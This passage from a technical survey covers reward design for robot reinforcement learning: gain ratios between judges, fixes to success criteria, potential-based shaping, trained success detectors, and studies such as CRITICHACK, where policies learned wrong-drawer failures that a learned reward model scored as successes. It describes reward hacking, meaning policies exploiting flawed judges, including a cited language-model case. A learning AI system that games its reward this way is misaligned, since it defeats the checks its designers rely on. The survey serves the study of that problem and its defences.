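gain ratio = (panel's gain) / (training judge's gain)

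Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.70, while the panel's rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The ratio of the panel's gain to the training judge's is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so the panel confirms a quarter of the apparent improvement. A ratio of 1 would mean that both scores rose equally, 0 that the panel's score did not change, and a negative ratio that the panel's score fell as the training judge's rose.

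The ratio measures how much of the improvement is real, not what share of the labeled successes are real. In this example, the trained policy passes the training judge 70% of the time and the panel 35%. If the panel is right and passes only attempts that the training judge also passes, half of the labeled successes are real, although only a quarter of the improvement is.

The ratio can also be low because the panel misses successes. When errors are random, each judge's measured gain is the true gain multiplied by its J. With a perfect training judge and a panel whose J is 0.6, the ratio would be 0.6 even if every new success were real. Running the panel on the labeled attempts from before training would give its J. If the panel's J were 0.8 in the worked example, its measured gain of 0.10 would correspond to a true gain of 0.125, still far short of 0.40.

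The ratio is unreliable when the training judge's gain is small. Gains of 0.02 and 0.01 give a ratio of 0.5, but with 100 episodes per measurement, each gain could easily be off by 0.1. Wan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report both gains along with the ratio.

A panel can also make the same errors as the training judge. If three models use the same camera, a hand in front of the object may cause all three to misjudge the result, and the ratio would then be close to 1 even for a robot that had learned nothing useful. For a criterion based on the gap between the robot's fingers, a better panel might combine an overhead camera, a scale and a person.

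So far the panel and the ratio are only proposals for robots. The survey cites a language-model experiment in which a weak judge's scores showed gains that an independent panel did not confirm, and the gap between the two widened as training went on. The survey found no equivalent for robots in the literature up to early July 2026. It also found no deliberate search for attempts that a trained robot judge would wrongly accept.

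The long run in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* comes close, but uses the simulator's record instead of a panel. At the run's best point, true success had risen by about 0.15. The reported error rates imply that the share of attempts the model passed had risen by about 0.20, so the gain ratio was roughly 0.75. It must have fallen later as true success declined. Luo and colleagues have since found in *CRITICHACK* that wrong-object failures can grow while the judge's accuracy and the policy's success rate both look good, in simulation and on a physical arm. Neither project used a panel of separate judges, so nobody yet knows what gain ratio is normal for a physical robot.

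## Correcting a hand-written criterion

Most repairs to a success criterion add something, such as a better measurement, a waiting time, a second sensor or a penalty. Each addition removes some false successes but can also reject real ones or give the robot something new to exploit. The recorded attempts that exposed the original fault are worth keeping so that the designer can test every revision on them.

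### Measuring the right point

When a robot earns a lifting reward by flipping or tilting the block, the designer can fix the criterion by measuring the height of the block's lowest point, recalculated at every step. The code then needs the block's shape and orientation as well as its position. For a brick 6 cm long and 2 cm high, misjudging the tilt by 5° moves the calculated lowest point by about 0.26 cm. That error is acceptable with a 3 cm threshold but too large for detecting a 3 mm lift.

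The new measurement still ignores the hand. If the arm knocks the block into the air, its lowest point clears 3 cm too.

### Requiring the condition to last

A tossed block comes down quickly, so requiring the block to stay above the height threshold for a minimum time excludes most throws. A block that rises 5 cm above the threshold stays above it for about 0.2 seconds, or four steps if the code checks 20 times a second. If the rule requires ten steps in a row, a tossed block has to rise 31 cm above the threshold to pass.

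Requiring a detection in all ten frames causes more false negatives when the sensor flickers. If the sensor detects a held block in 90% of frames, at random, only 35% of ten-frame stretches will pass. Requiring only eight of the ten raises that to 93% and still excludes the 5 cm toss.

A minimum duration also removes random sensor errors, but it is much less effective against errors that persist from one frame to the next. The table gives the chance of a false success in a failed attempt that lasts 100 frames, if 1% of the frames pass by mistake.

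| | One passing frame is enough | Five in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame's error is independent | 63% | about 1 in 100 million |
| An error has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame | 10% | 7% |

If errors persist across frames, the designer would have to require more than 20 frames in a row to bring the chance down to about 1%. Even that requirement fails if the policy can cause the error, for instance by holding the gripper at an angle that produces a reflection.

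### Adding a second sensor

Requiring two sensors to agree helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each sensor's test wrongly passes 3% of failures and misses 5% of successes. If their errors are independent, the combined rule passes only 0.09% of failures but misses almost 10% of successes. If both tests wrongly pass the same failures, the false-positive rate stays at 3%, and the second test may only add false negatives. For this reason, a camera and a force sensor are a better pair than two cameras on the same side of the bin. Coding agents have written criteria that combine vision and force.

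A second sensor can also measure part of the task that the first does not. In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, Nakahara and Calandra (2025) wanted a physical robot hand to lift fragile things without crushing them. Setting or reading the gripping force directly is generally not feasible with a multi-fingered hand, so they used a soft toy that makes a sound when squeezed too hard.

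In each trial the hand took hold of the toy, then shifted to a randomly chosen grip while a microphone recorded for 3 seconds. If the sound passed a set threshold, the code labeled the grasp not gentle. The arm then lifted the toy, and the grasp counted as stable if the toy stayed in the fingers for 4 seconds. The robot made 1,500 attempts in 25 hours.

| | Quiet | Too loud |
|---|---|---|
| **Toy held for 4 seconds** | 364 | 385 |
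| **Toy not held** | 609 | 142 |

If stability had been the only criterion, 749 grasps would have counted as successes, although just over half of them squeezed the toy too hard. Training on that label would probably have made the squeezing worse, because firmer grips were more likely to hold. If quietness had been the only criterion, 973 grasps would have passed, but 63% of those failed to hold the toy, because the surest way to keep it quiet is to barely touch it.

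Requiring grips to be both stable and gentle cut the share of successes from 50% to 24%, so the robot had fewer good examples to learn from. Nakahara and Calandra trained a neural network to predict stability and gentleness separately for any proposed grip. The robot then considered 100,000 candidate grips, discarded those with less than a 95% predicted chance of being gentle, and chose the most stable of the rest. Such a limit is safer than adding the two scores, because a large gain in stability can make up for a hard squeeze in a sum.

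In 100 tests of each method, the rate of stable and gentle grasps was 17% higher with a camera and touch sensors than with a camera alone, and 44% higher than with random grips. The researchers did not test a robot trained on stability alone, so the experiment does not measure how much the sound threshold contributed.

The sound threshold also produced errors, apparently because noise from the robot triggered it in some attempts where the fingers collided without holding the toy. The researchers tuned the threshold by hand and corrected some labels after looking at the attempts. They also describe the stability label, which a small statistical model computed from the finger joints, as specific to this toy. The microphone recorded only during the change of grip, so a policy that could tighten the fingers during the lift might learn to squeeze after the recording ended. The method also needs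 an object that makes a noise before it is damaged. For objects that don't, like a ripe peach, Nakahara and Calandra suggest other measures, such as visible deformation.

### Changing when the robot earns the reward

If success is checked only at the end of the episode, a block that the robot lifts and then drops no longer counts. If every episode has the same length, this also removes the advantage of reaching a false success quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and immediate rewards, a false success at step 20 is worth 0.82 and a real one at step 60 is worth 0.55. If both are rewarded at step 100, each is worth 0.37.

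When the reward depends only on the final state, the robot has no reason to hurry, and it has to work out which of a hundred actions earned the reward. The check also ignores earlier events, such as the arm knocking something over. If the policy controls when the episode ends, it may learn to stop while a tossed block is still in the air. The code can prevent this by waiting a second after the stop command before measuring.

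A different problem with rewards for partial progress is that a robot may learn to keep collecting them instead of finishing the task. In the stacking example, an arm that earned 0.25 per step for holding a brick could expect more reward from holding on than from letting go to stack it, until stacking worked about 42% of the time. If the arm earns 0.25 only for the first grasp, holding on adds nothing, so any chance of finishing the stack makes letting go the better choice.

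Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which behaviour the robot prefers. The stacking arm would still favour the quickest grasp over the one that suits stacking, and it would lose no reward by dropping the brick immediately afterwards. The policy also needs some record of whether it has already collected the bonus, or two situations that look identical to it will have different values.

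### Penalties and early endings

A penalty can discourage a specific trick or a specific kind of damage, but it also makes trying more expensive. Suppose a successful lift earns 1, a dropped block costs d, and doing nothing earns 0. A robot that succeeds with probability p gains by trying only if

p > d / (1 + d)

If a robot gets a reward of 1 for a successful grasp, a penalty for a failed one, and 0 for keeping still, the size of the penalty determines how often it must succeed for grasping to be better than keeping still. With a penalty of 1, it has to succeed more than half the time. With a penalty of 0.1, it has to succeed more than about 9% of the time. Random grasps succeed about 3% of the time, so with any penalty above about 0.03, the robot would initially learn to keep still. Designers can avoid this by adding the penalty once the robot has some skill.

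Ending the episode when something goes wrong protects the hardware and saves time. It also discourages the mistake if the robot would otherwise have gone on to earn reward. But if each step carries a penalty, ending the episode can encourage the mistake. A robot that loses 0.05 per step and cannot yet do the task loses about 1 over a 20-step episode. If pressing too hard on the table ends the episode, the robot loses the least by doing so on the first step. Early endings also deprive the robot of practice in recovering from mistakes.

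### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding a reward can change which policy is best, though one kind of added reward has been proved not to. In the late 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simplified version of the problem. Each move has a reward of −1, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A bicycle that goes one step forward and one step back gains 2 and then loses 1, for a net gain of 1, so it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

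Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for situations closer to success. When the robot moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Progress earns a reward, and going back forfeits it. In Klassen's example, the bicycle that steps forward and back now gains 2 and loses 4.

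To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, consider the extra rewards over an episode of three steps. Discounting multiplies the second by γ and the third by γ²:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

When these are added together, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends survive. For an episode of T steps, the total is

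γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every final situation to zero, the added reward totals −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how that environment behaves.

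The same proof shows why potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong success criterion. Suppose the criterion gives a discounted reward of 0.82 for a tossed block and 0.55 for a held one, and the starting situation has a potential of −0.5. Shaping raises both totals by 0.5, to 1.32 for the toss and 1.05 for the hold. The difference is still 0.27, and it would be the same for any choice of potential. Giving a held block a high potential would not help, because the robot would lose that amount again at the end of the episode.

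Shaping can, however, repair a badly designed reward for partial progress. If holding a brick has a potential of 0.25 and the discount factor is 0.95, the arm gains about 0.24 when it grasps the brick and loses 0.25 when it lets go. While it holds on, it loses 0.0125 per step. If it never lets go, these losses add up to 0.25 after discounting, so it gains nothing by holding on. Unlike the one-time bonus, this reward also doesn't encourage the arm to grasp the brick and drop it.

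The added reward leaves the criterion unchanged only if the potential is zero when an episode ends. If an episode stops after 50 steps while the arm is in a situation with a potential of 1, and the code doesn't reset that potential to zero, the arm keeps a bonus of 0.61. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a potential of zero even when a time limit cuts the episode short. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately drops this requirement, because with zero potential at the end, a failed episode that came close to the goal has the same total as one that never moved. This gives up the guarantee that the criterion stays the same to try to speed up learning.

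The proof covers which policy is best, but not how quickly or safely a robot finds it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect as giving the learner initial estimates of how much reward each situation will lead to. Good estimates therefore help the robot learn, but it has to unlearn bad ones. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this exact equivalence holds for learners that store their estimates in a table and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

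Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how the choice of potential affects learning. Their simulated agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal, and in one version a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. A potential based on the shortest route around the lava helped the agent learn faster than it did without shaping. One based on straight-line distance did not speed up learning, and the agent died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

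The deaths happened because the potential was set to 0 whenever an episode ended. It started at −1 and rose towards 0 at the goal. Halfway there, a normal step forward earned at most about 0.12, but a step into the lava ended the episode and raised the potential from about −0.5 to 0, earning the agent about 0.5. This gain cancels out over the whole episode, but an agent that has only begun to learn reacts to the immediate reward. A robot arm would have the same problem if dropping the block ended the episode. Adding a constant to make the potentials positive turns the gain into a loss, but also reduces the reward for reaching the goal.

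Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without subtracting anything for going back. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

### Writing order and duration into the rule

Some tasks depend on the order of events or on how long a condition lasts, which a single threshold cannot express. A *temporal-logic specification* expresses these requirements as a formula built from measurements and terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", with time limits attached. For a lifting task, it might require that, within 10 seconds, the block's lowest point rises above 3 cm and stays there for 2 seconds, and that the force on the wrist never exceeds 20 newtons.

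A program can check such a formula and return true or false, but it can also return a number, which Wan and colleagues call the *satisfaction margin*. The margin is positive if the attempt satisfied the formula and negative if it did not, and its size indicates by how much. The usual way to calculate it takes the lowest value for "always", the highest for "eventually", and the smaller of two margins for "and". For the height condition alone, the program finds the lowest height in each 2-second stretch, takes the best stretch, and subtracts 3 cm:

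| Attempt | Lowest height in the best 2 seconds | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Block held, varying between 3.4 and 5 cm | 3.4 cm | +0.4 |
| Block held steadily at 2.5 cm | 2.5 cm | −0.5 |
| Block tossed to 8 cm | 0 cm | −3 |

The toss scores no higher than leaving the block on the table. The near miss scores higher than both, so the robot has an incentive to keep improving it. A margin also gives the robot an incentive to lift higher than 3.1 cm, which a yes-or-no criterion does not.

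A robot that maximises this margin may raise the block to the ceiling unless the formula includes an upper limit. The units also matter. If the height margin is 0.4 cm and the force margin is 8 newtons, the score is the smaller number, 0.4, so the robot has no reason to press less hard. Measuring height in millimetres would change that margin to 4 even if the robot behaved identically. And because "always" takes the lowest value over the 2 seconds, an arm that holds the block for 1.5 seconds scores the same as one that never lifts it. Wan and colleagues' method, TGPO, addresses this by splitting the formula into subgoals and rewarding the robot for reaching each one.

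The larger obstacle is measurement, because a margin is only as accurate as the positions and forces used to calculate it. Wan and colleagues describe using the margin as a direct training reward only where the exact state is available, as in a simulator. A formula also doesn't account for hazards that its author left out.

### Keeping the plain reward and making success easier to find

A designer can keep the sparse reward and start some episodes close to success, instead of adding partial rewards. Popov and colleagues did this for their simulated stacking task. In each episode, an arm that could already do the task ran for a random number of steps, from one up to the number it usually needed, and then the learning arm took over.

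Suppose a task has ten stages, and an untrained arm gets through each one by chance 30% of the time. It would finish about 6 in a million attempts that start from the beginning, but 30% of those that start at the last stage. Once it has learned the last stage, it also earns a reward fairly often when it starts one stage earlier, and it can work back in this way to the beginning.

In every training run, the robot learned to stack within a million steps, whereas learning took up to ten million with the usual starting positions and carefully designed partial rewards. A cruder version started some episodes with both bricks on the table and others with one brick already in the gripper. It failed when the only reward was for a finished stack, presumably because the gap between the two starting points was still too wide to cross by chance.

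This approach needs a person or a policy that can already do at least part of the task, and on a physical robot every assisted start takes time. It avoids the errors that partial rewards introduce, but it does not correct the success criterion. It may still help a little when the criterion is flawed, because real successes become more common at the start of training, and the robot learns from them as well as from tricks that meet the criterion without completing the task. The robot can still come to prefer a trick if it is faster or more reliable than doing the task.

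### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Designers often combine these repairs by changing a number, training again and keeping whatever works. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. The paper then tests whether rewards chosen this way work only with the algorithm the designer used.

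Booth and colleagues used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by true score. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again.

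A rank correlation of 1 means that the order stayed the same, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. For 107 functions written by people, correlations between different learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of these functions had an average score of 232,055 over a training run with one algorithm and a score of 107 with another.

The researchers also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Only 47% submitted a reward that made the right behaviour best in every layout of the grid. Most of the others submitted a reward that worked only when food and water were close together.

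Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly loose, because it gives each rejected reward three chances to beat the final choice and ignores the algorithm the participant chose. The evidence that so many rewards were wrong is stronger, since it does not depend on any learning algorithm.

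The main cause of the wrong rewards was that participants judged how good each situation was and gave it a matching number, which 83% of them did. One reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave it 0.3, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The stacking arm that did not let go of its brick is an example of the same mistake in a robot.

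Nearly all the participants (97%) added partial rewards, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them. For two of the four algorithms in the earlier comparison, the plain true score was the best of the 107 rewards. The study covers one simple grid world and no robots, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. The results are still a good reason to test a repaired reward with a second algorithm or discount factor, and to try the plain criterion before adding anything to it.

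### Changing the learner instead

A designer who cannot find every fault in a reward might instead make the learner more cautious about unexpected rewards. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) leave the reward unchanged and control which experiences the learner trains on.

Their method first trains on a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking and learns to predict rewards from them. After that, whenever a step's reward differs enough from the prediction, the program makes two temporary copies of the learner and trains both for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. It then runs both resulting policies and scores them with its current reward predictions, not with the reward it has just received. If the policy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards that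 experience and restarts the episode.

Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four grid worlds and three simulated movement tasks, each with a deliberate flaw in its reward. In one task, a simulated arm could earn 50 extra points by staying in a small hidden region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws. Agents trained with the new method did about as well as those trained on the true reward, but training on the movement tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

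Discarding the suspect experiences worked better than keeping them with a large penalty. The penalties built up in memory and stopped the temporary copies from learning the trick, so the program could no longer detect where a new experience would lead.

Much of the protection comes from the clean data at the start. In the task where the researchers varied the amount of clean data, the method did no better than an ordinary learner without it. In five of the seven tasks, training on the initial reward predictions and never updating them worked as well as training on the true reward. In the other two it worked less well, and the comparison between copies improved the results.

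For a robot with a flawed success criterion, clean data may be hard to get. If the arm sometimes knocks the block upwards in its first hundred attempts and the criterion passes those attempts, the program will learn to predict a reward for knocking and have no basis for rejecting it later. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when it already predicts a high reward for the flawed behaviour. If the first attempts contain no successes, the program cannot learn from them that a real lift is better than a knock. A person would probably have to supply some checked successes.

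The method also has to predict what each policy would do. In most tests it used the simulator itself, although a learned model worked in one simple grid world. In another grid world, a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, and the method worked only when the program had a model of the world that the bucket did not distort. Physical robots rarely have such a model, and Opryshko and colleagues did not test the method on hardware.

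## Replacing the written rule with a trained success detector

Some tasks have no easily measured quantity to which a designer could apply a threshold. For example, no ordinary sensor measures whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box, and a rule that determined this from camera pixels would be long and fragile. The designer can instead collect images of success and failure and train a neural network to tell them apart. This network is called a *success detector*, and its output supplies the reward.

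### From labeled images to a reward

A person photographs the outcomes of some attempts and labels each image a success or a failure. For any image, the network outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image shows a success. The training penalty is −ln p for each image of a success and −ln(1 − p) for each image of a failure, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. For an image of a success, the penalty is 4.6 if p is 0.01 and 0.1 if p is 0.9.

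The code can compare p with a threshold and give a reward of 1 or 0. It can also give ln p as the reward at every step, as Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) did in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. The logarithm tends to rise as the scene looks more like a success, so the robot gets some guidance before it first succeeds. But it also rewards images the detector is unsure about. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the reward by 87% as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.85, an image at 0.5 would earn nothing.

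A detector learns only from the images in its training set, and its output p can be almost anything on very different images. Suppose 0.1% of a robot's images of failed attempts wrongly pass the threshold. A test on 200 of these images would show no errors 82% of the time. A robot that produces 20,000 of them in a few hours will get about 20 errors, and training then makes the states in those wrongly passed images more common.

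Singh and colleagues argue that a detector trained in advance can avoid mistaking failure for success only if its failed examples cover everything the robot might do, which nobody can photograph beforehand. When they trained a physical arm with such a detector, the arm failed all ten test trials on each of three tasks.

### The policy's own states as negatives

If the detector's training images don't include the states that fool it, the obvious remedy is to add them. Fu and colleagues did this in 2018 with VICE (variational inverse control with events), which Singh and colleagues describe and extend. A person supplies only examples of success, and everything the robot does counts as a failure. Training alternates between the policy, which moves towards states that score well, and the detector, which learns to score those states lower.

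This seems self-defeating, because the robot's real successes also count as failures. A simplified calculation shows why it can still work. Suppose each round of training uses equal numbers of example images and robot images. If a certain kind of image makes up a share e of the examples and a share q of the robot's images, the score that minimises the training penalty is

p = e / (e + q)

A trick that appears in none of the examples has e = 0, so it scores 0 however often the robot repeats it. If all the examples show one kind of success, that success scores 0.98 when it makes up 2% of the robot's images, and it still scores 0.5 when the robot does nothing else. (VICE's own formula also includes the probability that the policy gives to each action.)

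The calculation assumes that a trick and a success look different in the image. If a hand blocks the camera's view, as the simulated hand trained on human judgments did, the two may look identical and get the same score.

VICE also needs many examples. With only a few, the detector can memorise them and reject a real success because, say, a mug sits slightly to the left of where it sat in the examples. Singh and colleagues put the usual requirement at about 50,000 images and millions of practice steps. They cut the practice to tens of thousands of steps or fewer, mainly by letting the policy and the detector reuse stored experience.

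### Asking a person about the most convincing states

To reduce the number of examples needed, Singh and colleagues had the program occasionally ask a person for a label. At fixed intervals, it picks the image with the highest p since the last question and asks whether it shows a success. Only an image with a high p can be a false positive, and the policy is trained to reach such images. They had also tried asking about the images the detector was least sure of, a standard choice when labels are scarce, but this did not work well.

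When a person answers "yes" to whether an image shows success, the detector gains an example of success as this robot produces it. A "no" adds nothing under VICE, which already counts the image as a failure.

The physical arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and slide a book into any empty slot on a shelf. Each task started with 80 example images. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours, during which the person answered 25 to 75 questions, one every 250 to 500 steps.

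| Task | Fixed detector | VICE | Questions only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten trials, so even a method that scored 100% could have a true success rate of about 70%. In simulation, where the researchers ran every method five times, the results for VICE alone and questions alone varied a lot between runs. Some of the differences in the middle columns may therefore be luck, but the difference between the outer columns is much too large for luck to explain.

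In simulated door opening and ball lifting, the combined method also did better than a reward that the simulator gave only for true success. Most runs with that perfect signal failed, presumably because the robot almost never received it. The detector's score rose more gradually, and the researchers had smoothed it further with *mixup*, which trains the network on blended pairs of images with labels blended in the same proportion. A flawed detector can therefore be a more useful training reward than a perfect success signal that the robot rarely receives.

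### Labels that keep up with the robot

A detector can also go out of date as the robot improves. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) used seven robots to learn 12 tasks, such as lifting a carrot or placing food on a plate. One detector used the final image of each episode to judge success at every relevant task.

People supplied images of successful outcomes and near-misses, such as an object beside the plate instead of on it. They filmed successes and failures in pairs so that the detector could not rely on irrelevant details. For example, if a person's hand appeared only in the successful images, the detector could learn to classify images by the hand.

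Once the robots started work, the lighting and background changed, and the robots reached states that nobody had filmed. People kept labeling images from these new conditions and retraining the detector, and ended up with about 5,000 labeled images per task. At two seconds an image, labeling all 60,000 images for the 12 tasks would take about 33 hours.

A detector can also score old episodes for a new task. While practising lifting any object, the robots had lifted a toy sausage 11,200 times, and those episodes became successes for the sausage-lifting task. A policy trained on all the sausage successes, but only on the 4,600 failures from the sausage task itself, succeeded 3% of the time. A policy trained on all 12 tasks, with failures borrowed from similar tasks, succeeded 39% of the time. Kalashnikov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the borrowed failures, many of which were good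 grasps of the wrong object. But the second policy was also trained on more tasks, so the comparison does not show how much the borrowed failures contributed.

### Looking for hard negatives before training

In HIL-SERL, the 2024 method that taught a robot to insert memory cards, the designer collects extra examples of failures that the detector wrongly marks as successes. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) followed the same procedure in *PAKT*, where an arm inserts pegs, memory modules and parts of data-centre equipment. Before training the policy, they looked for difficult failures, such as a part inserted only halfway, a crooked part, or a memory module touching the wrong slot.

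An operator steered the arm and held down a button whenever the image showed a success. Frames recorded with the button down were labelled successes and the rest failures, giving about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task. These numbers overstate the variety of the data. If the camera recorded at the policy's ten steps per second, 4,500 frames cover only seven and a half minutes, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. Testing the detector on frames held back from the same recordings would therefore overstate its accuracy.

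The detector stayed fixed during training, and the robot received a reward of 1 whenever the detector's output p exceeded 0.85. The detector replaced the written measurement but still relied on a written threshold, and the problem of repeated checks remained.

The trained robots succeeded in 98% to 100% of their final tests. Johannsmeier and Narang credit hard negatives with reducing false positives, but they did not train a detector without them for comparison. An operator also watched the training and took over when the robot went wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how well such a detector would work overnight with nobody there.

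### One model for many tasks

General reward models are meant to remove the need to collect images for each task. They take a video and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and score how well the video matches the instruction. RoboReward gives a score from 1 to 5. Robometer estimates the task's progress and the probability that it is complete at each frame.

The training data for *Robometer* included more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. For successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict progress that rises from 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no such obvious scale, so the model also learns to choose the better of two videos. It compares a success with a failure, a video of the named task with one of a different task, or a normal recording with one played partly backwards, which looks like a robot undoing its work.

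When a robot practises with Robometer, success still depends on a fixed threshold. The code ends the episode as a success if the model's predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. For RoboReward, the researchers used a score of 5 out of 5 as the equivalent. Each step before that carries a penalty of 1 minus the predicted progress, so a false success also lets the robot avoid further penalties.

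The researchers tested both models on an arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The arm started with a 20% success rate. After about 40 minutes of practice, it reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward, in 20 trials each. During training, RoboReward flagged 51 successes, but 45 were false, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer flagged 18, all real.

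The robot trained with RoboReward still improved, although 88% of the successes RoboReward reported were false. The scores for partial progress may have guided it well enough. On a harder task, putting toy corn in a pot and then adding the lid, the RoboReward-trained robot's success rate stayed at 20%, while the robot trained with Robometer reached 70%. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot dropped the corn beside the pot, so the robot moved on to the lid too early.

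Robometer's own developers ran this comparison and chose the tasks. Eighteen correct reports are also too few to rule out a false-report rate of up to about 15%.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, an outside team tested what a robot learns from Robometer. The simulated task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the drawer above it already partly open. A *wrong-drawer failure* is an attempt that fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made a wrong-drawer failure in 14.1%.

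Luo and colleagues trained copies of this policy for 5,040 episodes each. They rewarded one group with Robometer's success probability at the final frame and another for how far the middle drawer had opened, which the simulator could measure exactly. They then tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
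|---|---|---|
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with step costs and the 0.6 rule | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The increase of 1.6 points under true completion is small enough to be chance. All five runs with Robometer's probability raised the success rate but also made wrong-drawer failures more common, so someone tracking only the success rate would have missed the increase in these failures.

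The 0.6 rule favoured the wrong drawer. In 4,464 episodes from a more restricted form of training, it passed 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes, and about 41% of all its passes were false. It also passed wrong-drawer failures earlier, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 for successes. Because each step reduces the reward, the robot had an incentive to choose the wrong drawer, which ended episodes sooner and more reliably.

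The researchers then ran policies trained in simulation on a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion, a difference of 14.2 points between the two rewards (95% interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion.

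None of these policies was trained on the physical arm, so the trials show only that the habit carries over to hardware. Robometer's scores for the real videos suggest that training on the arm would also produce it. The starting policy's wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, while its successes scored only 0.34.

### Why the accuracy looked good

Researchers often measure a detector by how often it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts in simulation, Robometer scored 0.850, but only 0.539 when all the failures were wrong-drawer failures.

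The overall figure is an average, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer. The other 352 mostly made little progress, and Robometer separated them from successes with a score of 0.914:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

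The rising success rate has a similar explanation. Under the reweighting formula, an outcome becomes more common when it scores above the outcomes it can replace. The average score over all attempts was 0.32, while wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64. Training therefore replaced aimless attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer scored the failures slightly lower on average.

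Luo and colleagues tested whether the model used the drawer's name by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell below 0.02 for every outcome. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one. The score depended on the kind of action but hardly on which drawer the robot pulled.

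When Robometer's developers tested whether it could match videos to instructions, it chose the right video in 97.6% of pairs from different tasks. The videos in most of those pairs probably differed far more than videos of two drawers in the same cabinet would. Luo and colleagues recommend training such models on hard negatives that show the same action on another object in the scene.

Harder optimisation can make the problem easier to notice. In one run of the restricted training, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. But gentler training does not solve the problem. In the main experiments on a second drawer layout, the policies made more wrong-drawer failures at each checkpoint, and stopping early would also have given up the gains in success.

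### A check before training, and a stacking prediction

The reweighting rule needs only attempts by the untrained policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that a designer can make before training:

1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
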